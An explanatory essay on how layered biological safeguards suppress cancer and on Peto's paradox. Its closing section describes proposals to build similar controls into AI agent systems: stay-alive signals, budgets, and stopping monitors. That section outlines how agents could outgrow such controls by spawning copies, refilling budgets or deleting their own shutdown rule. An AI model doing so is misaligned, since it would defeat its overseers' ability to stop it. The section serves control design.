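Telomere shortening normally limits a clone's growth, but a cell that has already lost p53 and the retinoblastoma protein can keep dividing with worn-out telomeres. Its bare chromosome ends then fuse together, tear apart at the next division and fuse again, causing new mutations. Kastenhuber and Lowe link this cycle to chromothripsis, in which a chromosome shatters and the cell reassembles the pieces in the wrong order.

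### The layout of a tissue

The arrangement Cairns described in the gut protects the body without detecting anything. Suppose a pit in the lining has 2,000 cells, of which five are long-lived stem cells. A mutation in any of the other 1,995 normally leaves the body within days, so mutations can accumulate in only one cell in 400. Nesse adds that stem cells tend to sit in places sheltered from toxins and damage.

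The drawback of this layout is that the tissue depends on a few stem cells. *Balancing DNA repair* warns that too much apoptosis or senescence can use them up, although most of the evidence comes from animals with faulty repair or from animals and cells under unusual stress. A mutation that stops cells from maturing can defeat the layout, because cells that should have left the pit stay there and divide.

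Defences can also interfere with one another. Strong sunlight kills many skin cells, partly through apoptosis, and the survivors multiply to fill the gaps. If some survivors have lost p53 and therefore resist apoptosis, the death of their damaged neighbours gives them room to spread.

### Immune surveillance and escape

The immune system can remove cells that the other layers have failed to stop. T cells, a type of white blood cell, check the protein fragments displayed on other cells' HLA molecules. While T cells are developing, the body removes most of those that react to its normal proteins. One of the remaining T cells may bind to a fragment of a mutant or viral protein, and it can then kill the cell displaying that fragment. Natural killer cells, another type of white blood cell, attack cells that display too little HLA.

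In the early 2000s Robert Schreiber and colleagues proposed that a tumour's encounter with the immune system can have three phases.

- **Elimination.** Immune cells destroy the clone before anyone notices it.
- **Equilibrium.** Some tumour cells survive, and immune cells kill them about as fast as they multiply. This balance can last for years, during which selection favours the tumour cells that are hardest for the immune system to detect or kill.
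- **Escape.** Tumour cells begin to multiply faster than immune cells can kill them. They may have lost HLA or the mutant protein that T cells reacted to, or they may display PD-L1, a protein that switches T cells off.

A case from Scotland suggests how long equilibrium can last. Two people developed melanoma after receiving kidneys from the same donor, who had surgery to remove a melanoma sixteen years earlier and seemed cured. The donor's immune system had probably been restraining the few cancer cells that remained, but the recipients were taking drugs that suppress the immune system.

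Equilibrium is also a possible reason why tumours aren't seen to shrink and regrow, as Germain argued they should if they and the immune system were adapting to each other. Much of that adaptation could happen during equilibrium, while a tumour is still too small to detect.

A more aggressive immune system would remove more tumours, but it would also damage healthy tissue and could cause autoimmune disease. For example, drugs that block PD-L1 or its receptor free T cells to attack some tumours, but in some patients they also inflame the gut, lungs or glands.

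### How many steps does a cancer need?

If a cell has to get past several layers, cancer should become much more common with age. In 1953 Carl Nordling reported that the cancer death rate among men in four countries rose with about the sixth power of age, and suggested that a cancer cell results from seven successive mutations. Armitage and Doll examined this idea for separate types of cancer in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (1954).

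Suppose that a cell needs *k* changes in a fixed order, and that each has a small, constant chance of happening per year, *u*₁ for the first, *u*₂ for the second and so on. The chance that a given cell has had the first *k* − 1 changes by age *t* is about

*u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*ₖ₋₁ × *t*^(*k* − 1) / (*k* − 1)!,

where (*k* − 1)! means 1 × 2 × … × (*k* − 1), the number of possible orders, only one of which counts. Multiplying by the number of cells *N* and by the yearly chance of the last change gives the incidence, the rate at which new cancers appear:

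incidence ≈ *N* × *u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*ₖ × *t*^(*k* − 1) / (*k* − 1)!.

Risk is proportional to *t*^(*k* − 1), where *t* is age and *k* is the number of changes needed. With seven changes, a person of 70 should have 2^6, or 64, times the risk of a person of 35.

Armitage and Doll used deaths in England and Wales in 1950 and 1951 among people aged 25 to 74. For cancers of the oesophagus, stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas, the death rate rose in proportion to age raised to a power between 4.97 and 6.48, which fits six or seven changes. Cancers of the lung, bladder, breast, prostate, ovary and womb did not follow this pattern. Armitage and Doll attributed the exceptions to smoking, exposure at work and hormones, which alter the rate of some changes during a person's life or from one generation to the next. This explanation is plausible, but allowing such exceptions makes the model harder to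 refute.

The model predicts that the harm from an exposure depends on the person's age. An agent that causes the first of seven changes does the most harm early in life, because the altered cells then have decades to undergo the rest, whereas one that causes the sixth does the most harm later, when many cells have already had five.

Armitage and Doll considered it unproven that cancer takes seven steps. They noted that deaths from strokes, heart attacks and stomach ulcers also rise steeply with age, and that these diseases are unlikely to share one type of mechanism. Three years later, *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis* (Armitage and Doll, 1957) showed that a model with only two changes could fit the same kind of data if the first change produced a clone that doubled about every five years. The number of cells that need only the second change then grows exponentially, and between ages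 25 and 74 that curve looks much like a high power of age.

Yasui and Liu (2025) raise a further problem in *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis*. They found that models with 7, 10 or 13 steps all fitted the ages at which women develop pancreatic cancer. They also found that people who had already had cancer in one kidney developed it in the other at a constant rate for decades, whatever their age at the first diagnosis. If the second cancer still needed several steps, that rate should have climbed.

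Yasui and Liu propose that each person's risk rises and then levels off once a stable population of cells needs only one more change to become cancerous. The rate across all people keeps rising because they reach this plateau at different ages. People who have had one cancer may not be typical, so the kidney data don't establish how risk develops in everyone else. But a rare final step would help explain why healthy tissue contains so many driver mutations and so few cancers.

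*Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* (Martincorena, 2019) gives another explanation for that contrast. In middle-aged people, about one in four cells in sun-exposed skin carries a driver mutation, but the mutations are scattered across thousands of small clones. Most cells have one driver or none, and very few have the combination a cancer needs.

### The arithmetic of independent safeguards

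A simplified example shows why several layers can be so effective. Suppose that a tissue has 10 billion cells at risk, and that a cell becomes cancerous only if it loses every safeguard. Each safeguard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given cell during a lifetime, whatever happens to the others. The expected number of cells that lose all *k* safeguards is

10^10 × (1/1,000)^*k*.

| Safeguards | Expected failures per lifetime |
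|---|---|
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.00001 |

With three safeguards, nearly everyone would get this cancer. With four, about one person in a hundred would, and with five, about one in 100,000. Each extra safeguard fails as often as the others, but it makes the tissue a thousand times safer.

### Why real safeguards do worse

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, but in a body, one failure often makes the next more likely. The table shows the example recalculated with five safeguards under different assumptions. The clone size, the tenfold effect and the number of safeguards that share a fault are invented.

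| Assumption | Calculation | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| All five fail independently | 10^10 × (10^−3)^5 | 0.00001 |
| A cell that loses its first safeguard grows into a clone of 100 | 10^10 × 10^−3 × 100 × (10^−3)^4 | 0.001 |
| DNA repair fails first and makes each of the five losses ten times as likely | 10^10 × 10^−3 × (10^−2)^5 | 0.001 |
| One fault disables three of the five | 10^10 × 10^−3 × (10^−3)^2 | 10 |

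A clone that has grown a hundredfold is a larger target for the next mutation, so the expected number of failures also rises a hundredfold. If the clone grew a hundredfold again after each of the next three losses, that number would rise from 0.001 to 1,000. This is why Martincorena stresses that clones in normal tissue stay small. The clone in Armitage and Doll's two-stage model, which doubles every five years, would reach about 1,000 cells in 50 years. In the example, that growth would cancel the benefit of one safeguard. But the tissue would then contain ten million clones of 1,000 cells, enough to fill it, so the calculation gives an upper limit. Some *NOTCH1* mutants do nearly fill the oesophagus, but they are among the less dangerous ones.

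**Faulty repair.** The third row includes an extra step, the loss of repair, and still gives 100 times as many failures as the first. The tenfold increase applies to every later loss, so faulty repair does more damage when there are more safeguards to lose. A 2007 paper, *Genetic Progression and the Waiting Time to Cancer*, found a similar effect in simulated tumours of the colon. With a normal mutation rate and a 1% growth advantage from each driver mutation, a benign tumour of 10 million to 1 billion cells could become cancerous within 5 to 15 years. With a mutation rate 100 times as high, 100,000 to 10 million cells were enough, even though each driver mutation gave an advantage of only 0.1%.

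Engineers call one fault that disables several safeguards at once a common-cause failure. Loss of p53 is an example, because arrest after DNA damage, much of apoptosis and much of senescence depend on it. In the last row, these count as three separate safeguards that all fail when p53 does. The expected number of failures rises a millionfold to ten, the same as with only three safeguards. Adding a sixth safeguard would cut that number to 0.01 if it were independent of the others, but would not change it if it also relied on p53.

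A shared fault can account for most of the total even if it is rare. If only one cell in a million lost p53, the last row would fall to 0.01, still 1,000 times the figure for independent safeguards.

A second common-cause failure is possible because the DNA at *CDKN2A* codes for both p16, which protects the retinoblastoma pathway, and ARF, which protects p53. One deletion can remove both, disabling the restriction point and the signal that would have raised p53 in response.

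Losing p53 removes several safeguards at once. Kastenhuber and Lowe explain that it also increases the rate at which new genetic variants appear.

Losing *p53* still does not produce a cancer immediately. Baslan, Morris and colleagues (*Ordered and deterministic cancer genome evolution after p53 loss*, 2022) engineered mice in which pancreatic cells with an overactive *Kras* gene glowed in two colours. A cell that lost its last working copy of *p53* also lost one of the colours, so the team could identify and collect these cells before any tumour appeared. Few of them were dividing at that stage, and they rarely started tumours when transplanted.

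Their genomes then changed in a consistent order, first losing pieces of chromosomes, then doubling, and finally gaining extra copies of some regions. Similar losses and gains occur in human pancreatic cancer. This result supports the idea of a common-cause failure, because losing p53 allowed the later changes. But the delay shows that other restraints still worked for a time, so the last row of the table exaggerates the effect of losing p53 alone.

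### People who lack part of a safeguard

Inherited mutations offer a natural test of layering, because one layer is missing from birth. In a child who inherits one faulty copy of *RB1*, retinoblastoma, a cancer of the eye, can start once any of the millions of cells in the growing retina loses the other copy, whereas in other children the same cell must lose both. About nine in ten children with the faulty copy develop the cancer, compared with roughly one child in 15,000 to 20,000 overall. In 1971 Alfred Knudson used the difference between inherited and non-inherited cases to propose that two losses are enough to cause it.

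*The real war on cancer* calculates that a single tumour suppressor can protect a tissue of up to about ten million cells if its cells hardly divide once it has grown. The embryonic retina has fewer cells than that. Larger tissues that renew themselves throughout life need more safeguards, which fits the fact that most tissues in people with one faulty copy of *RB1* do not become cancerous in childhood.

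People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, who inherit one faulty copy of *TP53*, have a higher risk of cancer in many tissues, as one would expect if those tissues share this safeguard. In a US National Cancer Institute study that followed carriers, half of the women had developed a cancer by about age 31 and half of the men by about 46. In the general US population, fewer than 6% of either sex develop one before 50. Many carriers still reach adulthood without cancer, so other layers must be stopping most of the cells that lose the second copy.

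The evidence on the immune system is more mixed. Organ transplant recipients take drugs that suppress immunity, usually for life. In 2011, Eric Engels and colleagues reported that a group of about 175,000 US recipients had roughly twice the cancer risk of the general population, though the increase varied greatly by type of cancer.

| Cancer | Risk compared with the general population |
|---|---|
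| Kaposi sarcoma | about 60 times |
| Non-Hodgkin lymphoma | about 7 to 8 times |
| Lung cancer | about twice |
| Breast and prostate cancer | no increase |

Viruses cause Kaposi sarcoma and many of the lymphomas in transplant recipients. Much of the increase in cancer after a transplant may therefore come from the immune system failing to control viruses rather than failing to kill cancer cells. Viruses explain the extra lung cancers less well, but recipients may have smoked more or had damaged lungs before the transplant.

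If immunity were an independent layer that stopped 999 of every 1,000 early cancers, removing it would multiply the risk by 1,000. The actual increase is far smaller. The drugs suppress immunity only partly, and recipients do not take them from birth, so the figures underestimate the immune system's effect. But they suggest that, for most common cancers, the earlier layers provide much of the protection, or that tumours that get past those layers can often evade immune cells too.

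### Why the defences are not better

Natural selection improves a defence only if the improvement increases the number of offspring. Suppose a cancer kills one animal in 1,000 before it can reproduce. A new safeguard that prevented every such death would raise average reproduction by about 0.1%. If it also slowed wound healing enough to lower reproduction by 0.2%, selection would remove it, even if it prevented many cancers in old age.

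*Is adaptive therapy natural?* describes the same weakening of selection with age as one explanation for the body's remaining vulnerability.

In the multistage model, defences that work well in youth can fail often in old age without getting worse. If incidence rises with the sixth power of age, a person of 75 has 3^6, or 729, times the risk of a person of 25. A cancer that affects one in 100,000 people each year at 25 would then affect about one in 140 each year at 75. Another layer of defence could lower both figures, but selection for it would be weak, because it would prevent very few cancers at 25 and most of its benefit would come too late to affect the number of offspring.

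## Does suppression keep pace with larger bodies?

Selection for better defences should be stronger in larger animals, because they have more cells that can become cancerous. A person has about a thousand times as many cells as a mouse, and a blue whale has about a thousand times as many as a person. In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that people also live about 30 times as long as mice. If every cell carried the same risk, people should have far more cancer than mice, but they do not. Biologists call this Peto's paradox.

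Most of the expected difference comes from lifespan. If risk rises with the sixth power of age, as in the seven-step multistage model, living 30 times as long multiplies each cell's risk by 30^6, or about 730 million. *Peto's paradox and the promise of comparative oncology* (Nunney, Maley and colleagues, 2015) quotes Peto's remark that human epithelia could be described as "a billion times more cancer proof" than those of mice.

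*Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Lynch, 2025) makes the same comparison between elephants and their much smaller relatives, rock hyraxes. An elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much as a hyrax and lives about three times as long, which should give it about 1.4 million times the cancer risk. (Lynch's total is ten times too high because of an arithmetic error.) In both species, about 4.5% of animals have cancer.

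### Expected cancer in a mouse, a human and a whale

Caulin, Graham and colleagues (2015), in *Solutions to Peto's paradox revealed by mathematical modelling*, worked out what equal risk per cell would mean for colorectal cancer. In their model, a stem cell becomes cancerous after *k* changes, each with a chance *u* of happening at any division. After *d* divisions, the chance that one cell has all of them is

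*q* = (1 − (1 − *u*)^*d*)^*k*,

and the chance that at least one of *C* stem cells has become cancerous is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*C*.

They set *u* at three in a million and *k* at six, with one division every four days. The table applies these values to each animal.

| Animal | Stem cells in the colon | Age | Expected risk of colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 120,000 | 4 years | about 1 in 5 trillion |
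| Human | 120 million | 90 years | 2.5% |
| Blue whale | 120 billion | 50 years | 53% |
| Blue whale | 120 billion | 80 years | almost 100% |

The human figure is about half the actual US lifetime risk of 5.3%. Nobody knows how often blue whales get colorectal cancer, but the prediction is implausible for a species that can live for more than a century. Whales do get cancer, though. *Return to the Sea, Get Huge, Beat Cancer* (2019) lists ovarian cancers and lymphomas in fin whales, and cites a study in which 27% of the beluga whales found dead in Canada's St. Lawrence estuary had cancer.

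A modest difference in each cell could cancel the whale's extra risk. A cell needs six changes to become cancerous, so reducing the chance of each by a factor of 3.2 reduces the combined chance by a factor of 3.2^6, or about 1,000. Slowing division to once every 13 days has much the same effect, as does requiring eight changes instead of six. Having fewer stem cells helps much less. Even with one stem cell in each pit of the gut lining instead of eight, 96% of whales would get the cancer.

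Nunney (2020), in *Resolving Peto's paradox*, starts with the mouse and gets a much less encouraging result for mutation rates. Suppose a mouse has a 1% lifetime risk of colorectal cancer, and a cell needs only three changes to become cancerous. In this model, a human has 3,000 times as many cells and lives 40 times as long, so the risk rises by a factor of 3,000 × 40^3, or 192 million. To cancel that, the mutation rate would have to fall by a factor of about 580, the cube root of 192 million. Nunney considers this far larger than the differences biologists have observed, and thinks that large animals have mainly added genetic controls, so that a cell needs more changes to become cancerous.

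Measurements in mammals suggest that both kinds of improvement are needed. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that the number of mutations mammals' cells accumulate varies only about threefold, while body mass varies 40,000-fold. Long-lived species must therefore gain mutations more slowly, which offsets much of the effect of a longer life but not the effect of having more cells.

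These models give only a rough idea of how much defences must improve, because they leave out the growth of mutant clones.

### The 2025 dispute

According to Lynch, four earlier surveys of between 36 and 1,060 species mostly found no link between body size and cancer. One did find a link in amphibians, and another found one in mammals when its authors changed the statistical method.

In February 2025, Butler, Baker and colleagues reported in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* that larger species do get more cancer. They used post-mortem records from 79 bird, 90 mammal, 63 lizard and snake, and 31 amphibian species. Most earlier studies had compared the percentage of animals with cancer in each species. Butler and colleagues instead modelled the number of cancers, accounting for how many animals pathologists had examined. They also allowed for shared ancestry, since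 related species with little cancer may all have inherited their defences from one ancestor.

In birds and mammals, the expected number of malignant tumours rose in proportion to

(body mass)^0.126.

An animal 1,000 times as heavy as another would therefore have about 2.4 times as many malignant tumours, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 4.6. If risk depended only on the number of cells, the exponent would be 1 and the number of tumours would rise a thousandfold, until nearly every animal had cancer. For amphibians and reptiles, the team used body length instead of mass and found an exponent of 0.403. An animal ten times as long, with roughly 1,000 times the volume, would have about 2.5 times as many malignant tumours.

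Butler and colleagues also estimated how much each species' ancestors had changed in size. Birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size faster had fewer malignant tumours than others of the same present size. In their model, this history was associated with 56% less cancer in the Asian elephant and 12% less in a small fruit bat. They concluded that growth control had improved as bodies grew. They found no such pattern in amphibians and reptiles.

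Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto had never claimed size and cancer were unrelated. The paradox was that cancer rises far less than expected from cell numbers, and Butler and colleagues' own results showed this. They also objected that the measure of past size change ignores direction. A lineage that shrank quickly gets the same score as one that grew quickly, but the shrinking lineage may have kept the defences of its larger ancestors. A lineage that grew quickly could also be poorly protected until its defences caught up. These objections weaken the evidence that growth control improved alongside size, but they do not affect the small exponent.

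Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, also argues that the size of the increase is what matters. If each cell had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming malignant, an animal with 10,000 cells would have a 1% risk and one with three million cells a 95% risk. In Butler and colleagues' data, the share of animals with cancer rose only from about 2.5% to 7% across a 3,000-fold range of body mass. Simons acknowledges that nobody knows the exact increase to expect.

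Compton and colleagues are right about Peto's original argument, but the definition that Butler and colleagues rejected was already in use. In 2015, Nunney and colleagues had defined the paradox as the lack of a statistical relationship between cancer and body size or longevity, and two of them, Carlo Maley and Joshua Schiffman, also co-wrote the 2025 reply. An early version of Compton's survey, *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (2023), described an increase with body weight as "contrary to Peto's Paradox". Lynch concludes that the paradox is false in the strict sense of no relation, but true in the looser sense that large animals have less cancer than their size predicts. Both sides accept the looser claim and agree that large animals have evolved better defences.

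In *Size, longevity and cancer*, Wensink (2016) calls the paradox circular because animals could become large and long-lived only if they resisted cancer well. This is a fair reason not to treat size as the cause of good defences. Lineages whose defences failed to improve may have stayed small or died out, so comparing living species cannot show how often the evolution of larger bodies failed. The argument does not explain how the successful lineages protect themselves.

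### The limits of zoo records

In *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (July 2025), Dujon, Biro and colleagues reanalysed seven datasets with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each effect. Malignant tumours were somewhat more common in larger mammals and amphibians, but there was no clear increase with size in birds or reptiles. The mammal result came from the same survey that Butler and colleagues used, so it is not independent confirmation. In separate records that counted only deaths to which cancer had contributed, larger mammals had slightly lower cancer mortality.

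Dujon and colleagues then tested how much the results depended on the number of animals examined. They shuffled the numbers of post-mortems among species 50 times, keeping each species' share of animals with cancer the same. In the larger mammal dataset, the increase in malignant tumours with body mass remained statistically significant in 42 of the 50 runs. In the two bird datasets, it was significant in only 8 runs for one and 12 for the other.

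Many species have too few records for a precise estimate of how common cancer is. If 10% of a species had cancer, pathologists who examined 20 animals would find no cases about 12% of the time (0.9^20). In the main mammal dataset, half the species had 41 post-mortems or fewer.

Captivity may also distort the comparison. Zoo animals eat different food from wild ones, exercise less and are exposed to different parasites, and large animals may get better veterinary care than small ones. Dujon and colleagues therefore consider the paradox unresolved, although they expect better data to show that large species get less cancer than their cell numbers predict.

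### Elephants

Each set of elephant chromosomes carries about 20 copies of *TP53*, whereas a human set has one. In 2015 Lisa Abegglen, Schiffman and colleagues exposed white blood cells from elephants and people to radiation. About 14.6% of the elephant cells died by apoptosis, compared with 7.2% of cells from healthy people and 2.7% from people born with only one working copy of *TP53*. Elephants therefore seem to destroy damaged cells more readily than people do, instead of repairing them.

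The cell experiment does not show that the extra copies protect whole animals. *Variable Gene Copy Number in Cancer-Related Pathways Is Associated With Cancer Prevalence* (Matthews, Nikoonejad Fard and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of the extra copies do not code for a working protein, so they cannot simply replace a damaged *TP53* gene, though some may affect p53 in other ways. Other large, long-lived mammals don't have the extra copies.

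Another candidate is *LIF*, a gene that p53 can switch on. A 2018 study found that one extra copy helps kill damaged elephant cells. But Caulin and colleagues counted five copies in elephants and seven in hyraxes, so the number of copies cannot explain the difference in size.

It is also uncertain how rare cancer is in elephants. In a response posted by Retraction Watch (2016), the elephant researchers put the lifetime risk of dying from cancer at 4.8%, based on 644 deaths, and discussed the limits of data from captive animals. Compton and colleagues cite estimates of 0.4% and 14.6% for malignant tumours in Asian elephants, and about 41% for all tumours, including benign ones. Butler and colleagues found fewer malignant tumours than expected in Asian elephants, but not an exceptionally low number.

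### Naked mole rats

The naked mole rat is a rodent about the size of a mouse, but it can live for more than 30 years. Of all the birds and mammals in Butler and colleagues' analysis, it had the cancer rate furthest below the model's prediction.

In 2009 Andrei Seluanov, Vera Gorbunova and colleagues found that naked mole rat fibroblasts grown in dishes stopped dividing at a much lower density than mouse cells, which they called early contact inhibition. This early stop depends on p16, while a second, later stop depends on p27, the protein normally responsible for contact inhibition in mice and humans. The mole rat so has an extra layer of suppression, but it is not fully independent of the others, because disabling both p53 and the retinoblastoma protein weakened the early stop.

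In 2013 the same laboratory linked the early stop to hyaluronan, a sugar chain in the extracellular matrix. Naked mole rats make an unusually long form of it. When the researchers reduced the hyaluronan, mole rat cells carrying cancer-promoting genes formed tumours in mice. Ten years later the laboratory put the mole rat's hyaluronan gene into mice, which then had fewer tumours and a median lifespan about 4% longer. The gene therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference in lifespan between the two species.

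Other researchers have questioned whether the main defence lies within the cells. In 2020 Fazal Hadi and colleagues added two cancer-promoting genes to naked mole rat cells, and the cells formed tumours when implanted in mice. The animal's immune system or the surroundings of its cells may therefore provide much of the protection. Veterinarians have also found a few cancers in captive naked mole rats, so the species' resistance is not complete.

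### Bowhead whales

The bowhead whale can weigh more than 80 tonnes and live for over 200 years. In 2025 Denis Firsanov and colleagues tested whether its cells need more changes than human cells to become cancerous, as Nunney's solution suggests. They disabled safeguards in whale fibroblasts and added cancer-promoting genes, and found that these cells needed fewer changes than human fibroblasts.

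However, the whale cells were better at repairing breaks across both strands of DNA. They made fewer repair errors and accumulated fewer mutations. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) describes this ability to maintain the genome as a key contributor to the whale's cancer resistance. Part of the explanation is CIRBP, a protein that whale cells make in large amounts. Adding the whale version to human cells improved their DNA repair, and fruit flies that made extra CIRBP lived longer and survived radiation better.

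Elephant cells seem to die readily after damage, while bowhead cells repair more of the damage. The bowhead result casts doubt on the idea that every large animal needs more safeguards in each cell. But the whale experiments used fibroblasts, and most human cancers start in epithelial cells. No one has a good estimate of how often wild bowheads get cancer, so the link between better repair and fewer tumours remains an inference.

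### Gene copies across mammals

If extra copies of tumour suppressor genes were a general solution, larger mammals should tend to have more of them. Matthews and colleagues looked for this pattern in 94 species. They sorted the protein-coding genes into 29,648 families and compared the number of copies in each family with body size, lifespan and cancer, allowing for shared ancestry. No family's copy number was associated with size or lifespan.

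Fifteen gene families had more copies in species with a lower malignancy rate, but none was associated with malignancy prevalence, which the study also measured. Among groups of related genes, the strongest result was for 12 genes that limit production of TGF-β, a signalling protein that can suppress early tumours but help later ones. Matthews and colleagues warn that the cancer figures for each species come from only tens of animals, and that the quality of the genome data varies.

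Individual species can still have many copies of one gene. Caulin and colleagues found 63 copies of *FBXO31*, a gene that helps halt division after DNA damage, in a bat that weighs 10 grams and can live for 34 years. The wider survey counts against a shared solution based on extra gene copies, but a gene can also become more active or work differently without being duplicated.

### Costs and delays

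No known defence gets stronger simply because the body is larger. Lineages had to evolve improvements, and these differed between lineages. For example, according to Dujon and colleagues, rodents heavier than about 10 kilograms switch off telomerase in most of their body cells, which limits how often those cells can divide, while many smaller rodents keep it switched on.

Butler and colleagues speculate that birds and mammals gained stronger defences through tighter growth control, but lost much of their ability to regrow body parts as a result. Amphibians and reptiles may have kept looser control because they still benefit from regeneration. This would explain why the team found no link between past size change and cancer in those groups, but nobody has tested the idea directly.

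The best compromise depends on how an animal lives. Nunney and colleagues describe a model in which selection favours stronger suppression in animals that mature late and, as they age, become more fertile and less likely to die of causes other than cancer. An alligator fits this pattern better than a mouse, which is likely to be eaten before a tumour could kill it.

Selection also can't reliably favour very small benefits. Nunney gives a rough threshold of 1 / (2*N*), where *N* is the effective population size, or about the number of animals that contribute to the next generation. With 10,000 such animals, a cancer must reduce average reproduction by more than about one part in 20,000 before selection can reliably improve the defence against it.

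Even above that threshold, better defences take many generations of animals to evolve, while mutant cells compete over days or weeks. Dogs show what can happen when size increases much faster than defences can evolve. People bred large dogs in far less time than wild mammals took to evolve large bodies. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* reports that cancer is the only cause of death studied that becomes more common with breed weight, and that a multistage model with four driver mutations may explain the increase. Inbreeding may add to the risk in some breeds, but large dogs also have many more cells than small ones, and breeders did not select for better defences against cancer.

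## Proposals to build the body's safeguards into AI systems

Unlike dog breeders, engineers who enlarge an AI system can redesign its safeguards at the same time, and some want to copy the body's. Their proposals are for systems built from AI agents, which are AI models that use tools over many steps to complete a task. Several agents with separate roles may work on one task as an agent team.

The worry behind these proposals is that a component could drain the system it serves without meaning harm, by following a useful local rule that gains it computing power, money, permissions or copies of itself. Suppose that each agent in a team may start a helper whenever it falls behind, and that all the agents use one database, which slows down as more of them query it. Each new helper delays the others, and they start helpers too. If each helper starts an average of 0.9 more before it finishes,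 the growth dies out. If the average is 1.1, one helper leads to about 117 in the fiftieth generation (1.1^50), although no agent has any measure of the load on the whole team.

*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats cancer as a constant risk in living systems where each part has its own goals and shared signals guide the parts towards common ones.

### Agents that shut down unless told to continue

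Many cells in the body die unless they keep receiving survival signals. Some nerve cells, for example, undergo apoptosis (programmed cell death) without a protein called nerve growth factor. In *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*, Sterritt and Hinchey proposed that software agents should likewise self-destruct unless they keep receiving a signal to stay alive. The proposal, part of a line of research that began in 2002 under the name apoptotic computing, adds this signal to two that engineers already used.

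- A heartbeat goes from an agent to its supervisor and means that the agent is running.
- A pulse also goes from the agent to its supervisor, and reports how healthy the agent is and how urgently it needs attention.
- A stay-alive signal goes from the supervisor to the agent. It means that the agent is still working in the right context and behaving acceptably. If the signal stops, the agent shuts itself down.

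The new signal is for agents that run perfectly but should no longer be running. Sterritt and Hinchey recall that the operators of a university computer retired it and, years later, gave its name to a new machine. The new machine then received emails up to three years old that other computers had stored. A software agent could likewise arrive late with valid credentials, install an outdated upgrade and bring down a network.

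A supervisor could instead order a machine to self-destruct, but the order might not arrive, and an adaptive machine might learn to ignore it. A machine that shuts down by default doesn't need such an order.

Sterritt and Hinchey's main example was a planned NASA swarm of 1,000 small spacecraft that would explore the asteroid belt. "Ruler" craft would coordinate "worker" craft, and a ruler would stop sending the signal to a worker that was damaged or disrupting the others. NASA would control every craft. For agents on open networks, which had no agreed security standards, Sterritt and Hinchey offered the idea only as a concept and reported no test of it.

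The main drawback is that healthy agents also stop when signals get lost. If the supervisor sends a signal every minute and one in a thousand gets lost, an agent that stops after one missed signal lasts about 17 hours on average. An agent that stops only after three misses in a row lasts about 1,900 years on average, but a misbehaving agent can then keep working for about three minutes after the supervisor cuts it off. These figures assume that signals fail independently. A network failure of a few minutes would shut down every agent at once, and an attacker could cause such a failure deliberately.

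The safeguard can also fail to stop a harmful agent. If the shutdown rule is part of the agent's own code, a change to that code can remove it, much as a mutation in *TP53* removes a cell's main route to apoptosis. The rule is safer if the computer that runs the agent enforces it. Each copy of an agent also needs its own signal, or one authorisation could keep a whole clone running. The supervisor has to be able to notice misbehaviour, because the safeguard protects against very little if the supervisor sends the signal automatically.

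*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of design fiction, imagines what happens without such a default. It is written as an invented technical standard from 2035 for passing on agents that run on a blockchain, a shared digital record that nobody can alter. A person normally pays for an agent's computing, sets its objective and answers for what it does. When that person dies, the agent keeps running with nobody responsible for it. An agent that needed a stay-alive signal from its owner would stop when the owner died, but only if something outside the agent could enforce the shutdown.

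### Budgets and stopping rules

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, compares several failures of agent systems to diseases. Banu likens false information that spreads from agent to agent to an autoimmune disease, and running out of computing budget to a loss of blood supply. Activity that has lost its stop signal is compared to cancer, as when two agents thank each other endlessly or a debugging agent keeps creating new bugs as it fixes old ones.

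One remedy is a fixed budget, which resembles the limit that telomeres set on cell division. If every step uses at least *c* units and the budget *R* never refills, an agent can take at most *R* / *c* steps. With a budget of 10,000 units and a minimum of 50 per step, it must stop within 200 steps. Banu points out that this guarantee disappears if the budget can refill, and telomerase defeats the telomere limit in a similar way. Copying also defeats the limit if each copy gets a fresh budget. For example, if every agent copies itself once in each of ten rounds, the total budget grows 1,024-fold. Making copies share the original budget prevents this growth.

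Banu's stopping rule tries to detect a lack of progress before the budget runs out. A monitor gives each message a novelty score:

score = *a* × (1 − *s*) / 2 + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *e*^(−*H*/*H*₀)).

Here *s* is the message's similarity in meaning to the previous one, with 1 for identical messages. *H* measures how hard the wording was to predict from the conversation so far, *H*₀ is a typical value of *H*, and *a* is a weight, normally 0.5. A message with *s* = 0.2 and typical wording scores about 0.52. A near-repeat with *s* = 0.98 and one-tenth of the typical *H* scores about 0.05. If the average score of recent messages falls below a threshold and no agent has reported the task finished or handed it to a person, the monitor shuts the agents down. It may try a new prompt first, and it can give a replacement agent a summary of what failed.

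Banu (2026), in *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?*, compared some of these designs with simpler ones in simulations.

| Test | Biological design | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Critical operations completed when demand came in bursts | 100% | 39.8% |
| Accuracy when an agent was settling on an answer | 96% | 2–40% |
| Accuracy when an agent was stuck in a plain loop | 57% | 94% |
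| Detection of 8 compromised agents among 20 | 87% | 0.5% |

The result for loops matters most to the comparison with cancer, because loops are Banu's example of activity without a stop signal. A simple detector of repeated messages was much more accurate on loops than the biological rule, though it also raised many false alarms. The biological rule was better at leaving agents alone when they were close to finishing, but only when the software that measured similarity captured the meaning of the messages.

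The two papers also define the danger sign differently. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* treats messages that are both repetitive and predictable as a sign that an agent is stuck. In the benchmark, such messages mean the agent is settling on an answer, and an agent counts as stuck only if its messages are repetitive but hard to predict. Exact loops are both repetitive and predictable, which may be why the rule missed so many of them.

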